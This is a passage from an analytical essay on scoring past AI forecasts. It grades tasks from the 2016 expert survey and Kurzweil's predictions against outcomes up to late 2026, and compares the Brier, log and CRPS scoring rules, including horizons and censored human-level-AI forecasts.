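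Levermore's other reversal, in the opposite direction, is less convincing. The task was to explain a machine's choice of moves in any game it plays well, in a way that a layperson finds concise and complete. He changed his verdict to "done" after ChatGPT explained its own moves in Scrabble and described what it imagined another program would be doing in an Atari game. Describing imagined play fluently doesn't show that a system can explain another machine's real choices. Both 2023 gradings count this task, and it's one of the six that make the researchers' forecasts look too slow.

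The survey's task of writing Python code to sort a list left unclear what the system could have seen in training. The system was to be "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples. OpenAI's Codex could write such code in 2021, but it had learned from public code that included sorting programs. Levermore argued that "given" refers to what the system receives when it does the task, not to what it saw in training. That is the more natural reading, but a respondent in 2016 may well have pictured a machine that worked out the sorting method for itself, which is a much harder problem.

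Summaries make these problems worse because they change the test. Alexander's table describes the laundry task as folding as well as the best humans, but the survey's standard was the quality and speed of the median clothing-store employee. The 2019 survey also changed some tasks. The robot assembling Lego sets, limited to non-specialised hardware in 2016, could now use specialised hardware, and the school essay became a ten-page college essay. Anyone who grades from the short labels may therefore be using a different test from the one the experts were given.

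### Twelve tasks, brought up to late 2026

The predicted dates here give the raw median followed by the pooled median. "Not by 2023" marks entries that received that verdict in both 2023 gradings.

| Task | Expected | Achieved | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 / 2050 | December 2025, with extra time | A program solved all 12 problems, 8 of them by the end of the contest | High for feasible, medium for done |
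| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2066 / 2059 | Disputed in 2026 | Machine-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions | Low |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 / 2026 | 2023 | Alexander counts it; Levermore didn't at his cut-off | High |
| Write Python code for sorting | 2026 / 2024 | 2021 | OpenAI's Codex | High, unless training on examples disqualifies it |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 / 2024 | 2022 | OpenAI's Whisper | Medium |
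| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 / 2027 | Not by 2023 | Both gradings | High for 2023, open since |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the bestseller list | 2046 / 2049 | Not by 2023 | Both gradings | High for 2023, open since |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021 / 2022 | Not by 2023 | Both gradings | High that it came late |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 / 2024 | Not by 2023 | Both gradings | High for 2023, open since |
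| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2026 / 2028 | Not by 2023 | Both gradings | High for 2023, open since |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 / 2022 | Not by 2023 | AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% | Medium for done, low for feasible |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 / 2019 | Not by 2023 | Both gradings | High for done, low for feasible |

A forecast can be clearly too fast or too slow even when we don't know the date the task was achieved. The laundry task was forecast for 2021 or 2022 and hadn't been achieved by 2023, so that forecast was too fast regardless of what robots have done since. The Lego forecast is less clear, because if a robot first managed the task in 2025, the raw median was slightly too slow and the pooled median slightly too fast.

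**Mathematics** contains the largest error.

The Putnam is a six-hour contest for undergraduates in North America, with 12 problems worth ten points each. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives the solutions of a program that solved eight problems by the end of the contest on 6 December 2025 and the other four over the following days. According to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), the best student scored 110 out of 120, the average was about 10, and the median was 2.

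Whether this meets the survey's standard, performing as well as the best human entrants, depends on how much time the program is allowed. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points, well short of 110. All twelve are worth 120, but the program needed several extra days, which students don't get. The first three problems alone took it 460 minutes of running time in total, more than the six hours a student has for the whole paper.

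The proofs are probably sound. The program writes them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, repeated the claim that a separate tool had verified them. The timing and the claim that the program worked alone depend more on the company's word. Two of the solutions surprised the company's staff, who had thought the problems, one in game theory and one in geometry, were out of reach (Axiom, 2026).

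The contest's time limit hardly matters for judging the forecast. A well-funded laboratory that could solve all twelve problems in a few days at the end of 2025 could very probably have made its system faster within a year. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several AI systems also got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The researchers' median was about 25 years too late. Even if contest conditions are required, it would be right only if progress stalled for a quarter of a century.

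Publishable theorems are harder to judge. In January 2026 the blog's author predicted that AI would probably not write a paper fit for a top journal that year. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed them. The author first thought the prediction had clearly failed, then called it ambiguous after several people objected that AI couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper.

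The 2016 survey doesn't require writing a paper, so that objection is weaker here. But it does require a system to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Answering a question that mathematicians have already posed doesn't meet that last condition, and a dozen results may or may not count as routine. A strict judge could still rule in 2026 that the milestone hasn't been reached. Even so, the forecast of 2059 or 2066 looks far too slow, because AI systems could do so much of the task four decades early.

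Whether AI could write the school essay was disputed for only a few weeks. Levermore's evidence that it couldn't included a teacher who gave two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. He soon agreed that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could do it, but kept his verdict because the chatbot came out after his cut-off. So the two graders disagreed about which month to use as the cut-off, not really about what AI could do.

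Speech transcription remains less certain. OpenAI found Whisper close to the level of professional transcribers in English, and the survey's milestone was only the level of a typical person. But the milestone also included a variety of accents and a noisy room, and one reader who tried a noisy recording thought Whisper did worse than a person would.

Under the survey's wording, a song or novel only had to be "good enough" to reach the chart or the bestseller list, so it didn't have to get there. Even a hit wouldn't settle the matter, since people might buy an AI novel out of curiosity, or a producer might have rewritten half the song. In both cases a judge would have to know what the system produced by itself. Judging the novel forecast isn't urgent, because no one can show it was too fast until the late 2040s.

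### Where the researchers were too slow and where they were too fast

The researchers predicted dates that were too late for mathematics and most tasks that involve writing, code or answering questions, and too early for several games and laundry. Levermore saw most of this pattern in 2023, and the Putnam result has since made it much more pronounced.

AI took longer than the researchers expected on some language tasks as well as some games, though poker came when they expected it. According to both 2023 gradings, AI couldn't yet handle telephone banking as well as a human operator, which the researchers had expected by 2022, or translate as well as an amateur who speaks both languages, which they had expected by 2023. The language tasks on which AI beat the forecasts mostly need one good answer, whereas a telephone banker has to be right on call after call without annoying customers.

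The grading also explains part of the pattern. Companies invested heavily in language models after 2019, so if a language task was feasible, somebody soon did it in public. Interest in games declined. A method that counts only public achievements will tend to make researchers' forecasts for games look too early, even if they judged the difficulty correctly. This doesn't explain much about the laundry forecast, because a working laundry robot would have had obvious commercial value.

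General AI systems have begun to catch up on games, but unevenly. Planned Obsolescence reports that one of Anthropic's models finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June 2026, which the author thinks is not far off a typical ten-year-old's time. In the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, AI agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly harder one. A person with 50 hours of practice can do much better. Neither result resolves any task in the 2016 survey, because the closest one allows less than ten minutes of play on a randomly chosen game.

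Firm conclusions are least justified in robotics. Of the three robot tasks in the table, only laundry has a clear verdict. The other two forecasts could still turn out either way when someone checks them against the 2016 wording. By late 2026 robots were sorting parts on car assembly lines with few mistakes, but that is weak evidence about whether they can follow Lego instructions or outrun a champion.

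### How far judges disagree: Kurzweil's predictions

Verdicts on Ray Kurzweil's predictions varied much more than verdicts on the survey. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made many separate claims about the world in 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, whose work on the 95 dated predictions appears earlier, asked volunteers to grade the same chapter. In 2013 he published 531 verdicts from nine people on 172 predictions. They chose "true" 27% of the time, "weakly true" 15%, "cannot decide" 14%, "weakly false" 21% and "false" 22%. The two favourable grades total about 43%, half of Kurzweil's own figure.

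Kurzweil had an obvious interest in the result, but that needn't explain the whole gap. He and Armstrong didn't agree on how many predictions the chapter contained, because a sentence with three claims can count as one prediction or as three. Half of the volunteers' verdicts also fell into the three hedged grades in the middle. From the same set of verdicts, Kurzweil gets 27% if only "true" counts and 43% if "weakly true" counts as well.

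Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with a larger group of 34 volunteers, who graded 105 statements. More than half of their verdicts were "false". Having that many judges makes it possible to distinguish a prediction that everyone rejected from one that split the group. Averaging the verdicts can obscure a split, because a prediction that half the judges call true and half call false gets the same middling score as one that everybody finds impossible to decide. A split calls for a clearer criterion, while an undecidable prediction may need more evidence.

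Expertise in the field doesn't make someone a reliable judge either. Researchers in a 2022 repeat of the survey predicted that AI would manage the poker task in 2027, eight years after the program that Alexander credits with doing so. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they kept every old task on the list, whether or not it had been achieved.

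### A rule for resolving predictions

A scorer should write down the criteria before looking for evidence, starting from the exact wording of the question rather than a label from a table. Where the wording leaves these points open, the scorer has to decide whether the task must be publicly done or only feasible, how much help a person may give, whether contest time limits apply, and which of the possible medians counts as the forecast.

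Several people should then judge each task separately and record their reasons before they compare notes. Discussion is useful afterwards, as Levermore's corrections show, but the first verdicts show how much the judges disagree. Each verdict of "done" should cite a specific performance by a specific system. When Planned Obsolescence used two AI models to help with grading, one at first answered that AI could already make a coherent four-minute film from a short prompt. Asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. They also disagreed about whether an AI agent had organised a child's birthday party, and one assumed that this had probably happened somewhere but hadn't been documented. That may well be true, but an argument that a task is feasible can't support a verdict of "done".

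Judges should also give a range of dates, from the earliest at which the task was arguably feasible to the latest by which a strict reader would accept it as done. For the school essay this is about 2022 to 2023, so the raw median forecast of 2023 was between exactly right and a year too slow, and the pooled median of 2026 was three or four years too slow. For StarCraft the range runs from 2019 to some date after 2023, so a forecast of 2020 may have been a year too slow or more than three years too fast.

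The last step is to compute the score at both ends of each range and publish both results. If a forecaster looks good at one end and bad at the other, the verdict depends on how the scorer resolved the question, and the scorer should say so. This is true of the StarCraft forecast and of the claim that the researchers as a group were slightly too fast in 2023. The verdict on the Putnam forecast holds at both ends, because no reasonable choice of date, median or time limit reduces its error of about 25 years by more than a few years.

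## Scoring probabilities and dates

After judges have decided what happened and when, a scorer needs a rule that turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. Most of these rules come from weather forecasting, where forecasters state probabilities every day and soon learn the outcome. AI forecasts are fewer and take years to resolve, and many of them are about dates, so the choice of rule can determine which forecasters score well.

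### Yes-or-no forecasts

The simplest forecast gives a probability that something will happen by a deadline. Write $q$ for the stated probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is

$$(q-y)^2,$$

averaged over all the questions. Someone who gives a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

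The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. To see why, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but states $q$. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$
$$=p(1-p)+(p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster controls only $(p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $q=p$. The other part, $p(1-p)$, measures how uncertain the event is, as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) also explains. Even a forecaster who always gives the true probability will therefore score badly on questions that are close to coin flips.

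Many rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose a scorer uses the plain distance between $q$ and $y$ instead of its square. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of $0.7(1-q)+0.3q$, or $0.7-0.4q$, and minimizes it by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *strictly* proper if honesty is the only way to get the best expected score. Counting a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50% is proper but not strictly so, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out. A forecaster who believes 60% expects the same score under that rule after reporting 99%.

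An improper scoring rule can rank a worse forecaster above a better one, so properness matters even when forecasters weren't trying to game the rule. Few people who predicted AI milestones in the 2010s could have done so, since hardly any knew how their predictions would later be scored. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) demonstrated the ranking problem with 10,000 simulated products that each failed after some number of months. One simulated forecaster knew part of each product's lifetime and the correct probabilities for the rest. Another had the same information but assumed the rest would take half as long on average, so its forecasts were systematically too early. An improper rule that simply rewarded a high probability density at the actual date ranked the too-early forecaster first, while two proper rules ranked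 the better forecaster first.

The log score, one of those proper rules, is $-\ln$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened on a yes-or-no question. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The log score penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong far more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. If the forecaster gave it no chance at all, the Brier score is only slightly higher, at 1, but the log score is infinite.

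### The event that came a week late

A yes-or-no score depends heavily on the deadline. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2022 survey paper, gives the example of a question about whether an event will happen by 7 July 2020, where the event happens on 14 July. Someone who gave it an 80% chance a year earlier would get a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. If the event had happened eight days sooner, they would have scored 0.04. Most people would think the forecast was about equally good in both cases.

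The Brier score is still proper here. Over hundreds of questions, some events would come just before their deadlines and others just after, and the luck would mostly even out. But the 2016 survey had only 32 narrow tasks, so a few close calls can noticeably change the average. Sometimes, too, all that matters is whether the event happened by the deadline. If a company's contract lapses on 7 July unless the system works by then, a score of 0.64 seems fair.

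When the deadline is arbitrary, the best remedy is to use all possible deadlines. The forecast is then the curve $F(s)$, the probability that the event has happened by date $s$. If the event happens at date $t$, the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,t)=\int \big(F(s)-\mathbf{1}\{s\ge t\}\big)^2\,ds,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{s\ge t\}$ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. For each date $s$, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will it happen by $s$?" The CRPS adds these up over every date, and if we measure time in years, the score is in years too. Taggart and colleagues suggest thinking of each date as the deadline of a different person who has a decision to make.

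The week's delay changes the answer only for deadlines within that week. For each of those, the Brier score goes from $(1-F)^2$ to $F^2$, a change of $2F-1$. This change is at most 1, so the delay can add at most seven days to the CRPS. If $F$ was about 80% throughout the week, the delay adds $0.6\times 7$, or roughly four days.

*Forecasting AI Progress* argues that a probability for every date removes the problem of close calls. That is true if the scorer uses the CRPS, but a full curve doesn't help much under the log score, which for dates is

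$$-\ln f(t),$$

where $f$ is the probability density, the rate at which $F$ is rising at the actual date. If a forecaster's curve reaches 100% on 7 July and the event comes on 14 July, the density there is zero and the log score is infinite.

### Scoring B and C

The forecasters B and C from the invented case show how differently the two rules can treat the same error. B spread the probability evenly from the start of 2020 to the start of 2040, C spread it evenly from the start of 2026 to the start of 2046, and the event came at the start of 2025. With $x$ counting years from the start of each range,

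$$\text{CRPS}_B=\int_0^5\Big(\frac{x}{20}\Big)^2dx+\int_5^{20}\Big(1-\frac{x}{20}\Big)^2dx=0.10+2.81\approx 2.9,$$

$$\text{CRPS}_C=1+\int_0^{20}\Big(1-\frac{x}{20}\Big)^2dx=1+6.67\approx 7.7.$$

C's score includes an extra 1 because C's curve was still at zero throughout 2025, after the event had happened. N said it wouldn't happen this century, so N's curve is at zero for at least 75 years after the event.

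| Forecast | CRPS (years) | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| B, 2020 to 2040 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| C, 2026 to 2046 | 7.7 | infinite |
| "2030", with no range | 5 | infinite |
| "2036", with no range | 11 | infinite |
| N, not this century | at least 75 | infinite |

For a single date, the CRPS is the number of years between the forecast and the event. C's median was the start of 2036, so a collector who recorded only "2036" would give C a score of 11 instead of 7.7. Keeping only the headline date removes the credit of more than three years that C earned by expressing some uncertainty.

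A single date should also be the forecaster's median if the scorer will measure the error in years. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, the fast forecaster beat the better one on this measure when both gave the average of their distributions (0.71 months against 0.73). When both gave their medians, the better forecaster won (0.69 months against 0.75). "I expect it around 2036" is therefore slightly ambiguous, because the date could be an average or a median.

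B gave each year a 5% chance, so B's log score is $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0. The score is useful mainly for comparing forecasters, because counting in months instead of years would add about 2.5 to every score and leave the differences unchanged. A forecaster who scores 1.1 lower than another gave about three times as much probability to what happened.

C and N both get an infinite log score, so the log score separates only B from the rest. The CRPS ranks B, C and N in the order most people would choose.

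### Is it worse to be far off or to rule out the truth?

The two rules can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, gave 2026 and 2027 a 50% chance each. D's CRPS is about 1.7 years, better than B's 2.9, because D was confident and only slightly late. But D's log score is infinite, the worst possible, because D gave no probability to 2025, when the event happened.

Anyone preparing for the event would probably have been better off listening to D, because D's dates were so close. But D claimed to be certain and was wrong, which matters when deciding how far to trust D's next confident forecast.

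Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that any proper rule will rank a perfect forecaster first in the long run, but different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after infinitely many forecasts. The scorer has to decide which errors matter for the purpose at hand, and should do so before looking at the results.

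*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the log score when scoring forecasts. Its main argument is that the log score depends only on the probability given to what happened, whereas a forecaster can do well under the CRPS if the event falls near their median, even if they thought that date impossible.

This can easily happen with AI forecasts. Suppose E thinks that either current methods will solve a task in 2020 or 2021, or the task will have to wait for a new idea until 2038 or 2039, with a 50% chance of each and nothing in between. If the event comes at the start of 2021, which E thought quite likely, E's CRPS is 4.6 years. If it comes at the start of 2030, which E ruled out, the CRPS is 4.3 years, so E gets a better score when the theory is wrong.

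I think this objection is weaker than it sounds, because a scorer compares different forecasters on the same event, not the same forecaster on different events. The CRPS ranks B and E sensibly whether the event comes at the start of 2030, when B scores 1.7 and easily beats E, or at the start of 2021, when B scores 5.7 and E wins.

The log score has the opposite weakness, because one bad forecast can ruin a long record. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues note in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023) that it is less robust because it severely penalizes occasional misguided forecasts. The CRPS, by contrast, can be quite lenient towards extreme misses, according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022).

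Old AI predictions need extra care because the scorer often invented the zero probabilities. If somebody said in 2016 that a task would take "ten to thirty years", the scorer might draw C's curve, which gives no chance before 2026, though the speaker probably didn't mean to rule out earlier dates. If the scorer instead spreads 5% evenly over the ten years before 2026 and leaves 95% in the stated range, C's log score drops from infinity to 5.3, while the CRPS only falls from 7.7 to 6.9. The infinite score therefore depended more on how the scorer drew the curve than on C's forecast.

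The CRPS is the better main score when the scorer had to reconstruct the forecaster's distribution. The log score is most useful when forecasters entered their own probabilities and knew that giving zero probability to what actually happens earns an infinite penalty, as on the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses it.

### Forecasts that allow for "never"

The ordinary CRPS doesn't work for forecasts that give some probability to a machine never doing a task. If B had put 10% on "never", B's curve would level off at 90%. Each year after 2040 would then add $0.1^2$, or 0.01 years, to the score, and the sum would grow without limit, making B's score infinitely bad.

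Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out the possibility of "never". *Forecasting AI Progress* fits each person's answers with a curve that must eventually reach 100%, so a respondent who doubted that human-level AI would ever come is recorded as certain that it will. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that it is partly why the combined curve rises so steeply.

Taggart and colleagues offer a better solution, which is to stop counting at a fixed date, the *horizon*:

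$$\text{CRPS}_h(F,t)=\int_{-\infty}^{h}\big(F(s)-\mathbf{1}\{s\ge t\}\big)^2\,ds.$$

Nothing after $h$ affects the score, so "in 2150" and "never" count the same if the horizon is 2100. The rule remains proper for everything before the horizon. The log score also works with a horizon. If the event happens by $h$, the scorer uses the density as before. Otherwise the score is $-\ln(1-F(h))$, where $1-F(h)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to later dates and "never". An average date doesn't work, because it depends on the forecaster's beliefs about dates long after the horizon. This is another reason for collectors to ask for medians.

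The choice of horizon affects the scores a lot:

| Scoring stops at the start of | B | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2036 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 11 |
| 2046 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 21 |

With a horizon of 2026, C and N score equally badly, because both gave the event no chance of happening by then. Only a later horizon separates their scores, because C expected the event fairly soon and N didn't. If scoring had stopped just before the event, B would have come last, because only B gave it any chance of happening by then. Scorers will face the same situation when they apply *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) and similar methods to forecasts of events that haven't happened yet.

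Another option is to score the natural logarithm of the wait instead of the date. A forecaster who expects a wait of 5 years when it takes 10 is off by 5 years, and so is one who expects 50 when it takes 55. Most people would think the first forecast was much worse, and the log scale reflects this, with errors of 0.69 and 0.10.

Bosse and colleagues recommend this for epidemic forecasts, where case numbers can differ by factors of thousands. They show that the CRPS stays proper after the change and roughly measures relative error. If we count waits from the start of 2016, B scores 0.24, C scores 0.58 and a bare "2036" scores 0.80, which is the same order as before.

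Taking logarithms reduces the penalty for very late dates, but it doesn't solve the problem of "never". If B's curve levels off at 90%, the score still grows without limit, only more slowly. A scorer who uses the log scale for forecasts that allow for "never" therefore also needs a horizon.

### A Brier score for the 2016 survey

The best-known score for AI forecasts from the 2010s is Levermore's Brier score for the 2016 expert survey. Calculating a Brier score requires a probability for a particular date, and he chose the date 5.5 years after the survey.

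He converted the researchers' 10%, 50% and 90% dates to probabilities by rounding down. If the 10% date had passed by then but the 50% date hadn't, he scored the forecast as 10%. For the school essay, the median dates were 2, 7 and 15 years after the survey, so it counted as 10%, even though the 5.5 years that had passed were most of the way from the 10% date to the 50% date. Tasks whose 10% date hadn't yet arrived also counted as 10%. This left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50%, and one, poker, at 90%.

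The result was a Brier score of 0.19. It rose to 0.21 in Levermore's revised article, after he reversed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining moves in a game. The StarCraft reversal had no effect, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. The other task had a 10% forecast, so reversing its verdict raised its score from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks. That reversal was also the less convincing of the two, so there is a reasonable case for keeping 0.19.

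Levermore compares the researchers' score of 0.21 with 0.25 for saying 50% every time and 0.33 for picking probabilities at random. The researchers did better than both, but both are easy to beat. He judged that ten of the 32 tasks had been done, so giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that figure in 2016, but giving every task a 20% chance would still have scored about 0.23, and 40% about 0.22.

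Levermore randomly swapped the researchers' forecasts between tasks to test whether they knew which tasks would come first, which gave a score of 0.31. That was a single unlucky draw, and the average over all possible swaps is about 0.27 under his rounding rule. The researchers' 0.21 is better than that, so they had some idea of the order. But they also gave a probability of 50% or more to four tasks that hadn't been done, and those misses worsened their score by about as much as knowing the order improved it.

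Levermore worried that rounding down was unfair to the researchers. It did make their forecasts look slower than they were. The rounded probabilities add up to 6.8 tasks done by the cut-off, while his own rough estimate from the same answers was about nine. But rounding hardly changed the Brier score, which is 0.22 if we instead draw straight lines between the survey's dates (starting from zero at the time of the survey and stopping at 90%). The higher probabilities improve the score on tasks that were done and worsen it on tasks that weren't, such as Angry Birds.

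### What if every wait had been longer or shorter?

Levermore tested whether the researchers' forecasts were generally too slow or too fast. He multiplied or divided every predicted wait by 1.2 and by 1.5, then scored the altered forecasts. If the forecasts had generally been too slow, shortening the waits should have improved the score.

| Change to every wait | First version | After the two reversals |
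|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The first version of the article is inconsistent about the factor of 1.5. Its body gives the figures in the table, 0.27 for longer waits and 0.26 for shorter ones, but its summary swaps them. The revised article gives 0.26 for longer waits and 0.29 for shorter ones in both places.

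Neither lengthening nor shortening the predicted waits improved the score, so as of 2023 the test showed no sign that the predictions were generally too early or too late. This fits Alexander's verdict of "just right" the same year.

The test is too weak to prove much, though. Rounding spoiled the half that used longer waits. A forecast already at 10% couldn't go any lower, so lengthening the waits could affect only the eight tasks that started at 50% or more. If all eight had dropped to 10%, the score would have been 0.26, which is what Levermore reports for waits 1.5 times longer. Waits fifteen times longer would also have given 0.26, so it's hard to learn from this test whether people's forecasts were slightly too early.

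With linear interpolation instead of rounding, the original forecasts score 0.22, compared with 0.23 when the waits are 1.5 times longer and 0.25 when they are 1.5 times shorter. The original forecasts still score best, but the gaps are now only about as large as the effect of one disputed verdict.

A single factor also misses errors in opposite directions. Shortening every wait improves the forecasts for writing and coding tasks, where the researchers' dates were too late, but worsens their forecasts for games. The researchers could have been badly wrong about both and still have passed this test.

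Another problem with the cut-off is that scoring at one early date makes a forecast that is far too slow look good, just as scoring each year separately did for N. The Putnam mathematics competition is the clearest example. The researchers had given a program only a 10% chance of winning within fifteen years. No program had come close by 2023, so the forecast got a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01, one of their best. Less than three years later, their median turned out to be about 25 years too late.

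Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave his own predictions about AI a Brier score of 0.22, close to the survey's 0.21, and called it slightly better than chance. The similar scores don't show that he and the researchers were equally good, because his questions were different and may have been easier or harder. He did best in areas he knew well or where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he had relied on a few bullish experts or a vague sense that a field was hot.

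Scores can depend on which questions are chosen, even from one source. One analysis gave Metaculus users a score of 0.237 on yes-or-no AI questions, but *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* objects that it looked at only a small subset of the questions. The later review covers 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 with numerical or other continuous answers.

### Using the survey's dates directly

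A scorer doesn't have to turn the survey's dates into probabilities. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) gives a score for a date $d$ by which the forecaster thinks the event has probability $\tau$:

$$2\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{t\le d\}-\tau\big)\,(d-t).$$

Each year of error adds $2\tau$ to the penalty if the event comes after the stated date, and $2(1-\tau)$ if it comes before. A late event therefore adds little to the penalty for a 10% date, which forecasters expect to pass without the event, and a lot to the penalty for a 90% date. The average penalty over many evenly spaced probabilities is the CRPS, so an average over 10%, 50% and 90% is a rough version of it.

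For writing Python code, the median 10%, 50% and 90% dates were 3, 10 and 20 years after the survey, and AI managed it in 2021, after five years. The 10% date was two years too early, for a penalty of 0.4. The 50% date was five years too late, for a penalty of 5. The 90% date was fifteen years too late, but its penalty is only 3 because a 90% date should usually fall after the event. The average penalty is 2.8 years. Levermore's method counted these answers as a 10% forecast that went wrong, and didn't record whether the researchers had missed by five years or fifty.

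This method needs the date each task was done, but most of the 32 tasks had not been done as of 2023. Taggart and colleagues therefore choose a horizon and replace any later date with it, in both the forecasts and the outcomes. A task still not done at the horizon then counts against a forecaster who expected it earlier, by the number of years between the predicted date and the horizon.

### Matching the rule to the claim

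| What the forecaster gave | Rule | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for a deadline that matters in itself | Brier score | An event one day late counts as a complete miss |
| A probability for an arbitrary deadline | Brier score, over many questions | Close calls can dominate a short list |
| A single year | Error in years | Fair only if the year is the forecaster's median |
| Dates for 10%, 50% and 90% | Average of the three date scores | Tasks not yet done need a horizon |
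| A full distribution in the forecaster's own numbers | CRPS and log score | The two may rank forecasters differently |
| A phrase that the scorer turned into a distribution | CRPS | An infinite log score may be the scorer's fault |
| A distribution that includes "never" | CRPS or log score with a horizon | An early horizon flatters forecasts that are too slow |
| Waits ranging from a few years to many decades | CRPS on the logarithm of the wait | "Never" still needs a horizon |
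| "Someday", with no date or probability | None | Report how many there were |

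## Scoring forecasts of human-level AI before it has arrived

Forecasters in the 2010s cared most about when human-level AI would arrive, and it has not arrived yet. In late 2026, a scorer knows only that the wait from a 2016 forecast is longer than ten years. Statisticians call such a forecast *censored*. The term is common in medical research, where a trial often ends while some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that those patients outlived the trial.

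Some researchers think human-level AI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in which 22.3% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed. The poll was small and run by a news site. Its definition helps explain the result, since an AI counted if it could only do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Most forecasts from the 2010s were about a harder milestone, and hardly any two were about the same one.

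### What the dates referred to

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made the individual forecast that is easiest to score, because he gave a spread of dates and kept repeating it. In a 2011 interview with Alexander Kruel, he gave roughly human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His yearly blog posts around that time also centred on 2028, barring a nuclear war or similar disaster. In an October 2023 interview, he still gave about even odds for 2028.

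Since before the 2010s, Ray Kurzweil has predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. He kept the date in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", avoiding the phrase "human-level", which some researchers dislike. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

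The 2040 figure depends a lot on who replied. People at two AGI conferences in Oxford supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and their median was 2040. The median was 2048 among people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 both among members of the Greek AI association and among the most cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom also excluded answers of "never" from their averages. Twenty-eight people gave that answer for the 90% date, so 2075 describes only those who thought the probability would ever reach 90%.

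The forecast date depends heavily on which event is being forecast. In a survey at a 2009 AGI conference, the median dates from 21 respondents were 2030 for AI passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Müller and Bostrom's choice of respondents and polled fellows of the main American association for AI research. Of the 80 who answered, none expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Someone could agree with the median answers of both surveys, because Etzioni had asked about an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" rather than human-level AI. So far, only the forecast that superintelligence would not arrive within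 ten years can be scored, and nearly everyone would say that it has held.

Robin Hanson, an economist, asked AI researchers about the past instead of the future. Around 2012 he reported that when he asked how far their own subfields had come toward human-level ability in twenty years, most said 5 to 10% of the way. If a field covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in $y$ years and keeps the same pace, the remaining wait is

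$$y\,\frac{1-f}{f},$$

or 180 to 380 years for those answers.

AI Impacts later put a version of his question into its own surveys. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got a median of 19 years this way. The estimate is very sensitive to $f$ when $f$ is small. The method also assumes a steady pace, though 60% of the 2023 respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. And it gives a date for only one subfield at a time, which could reach human level long before AI does in general.

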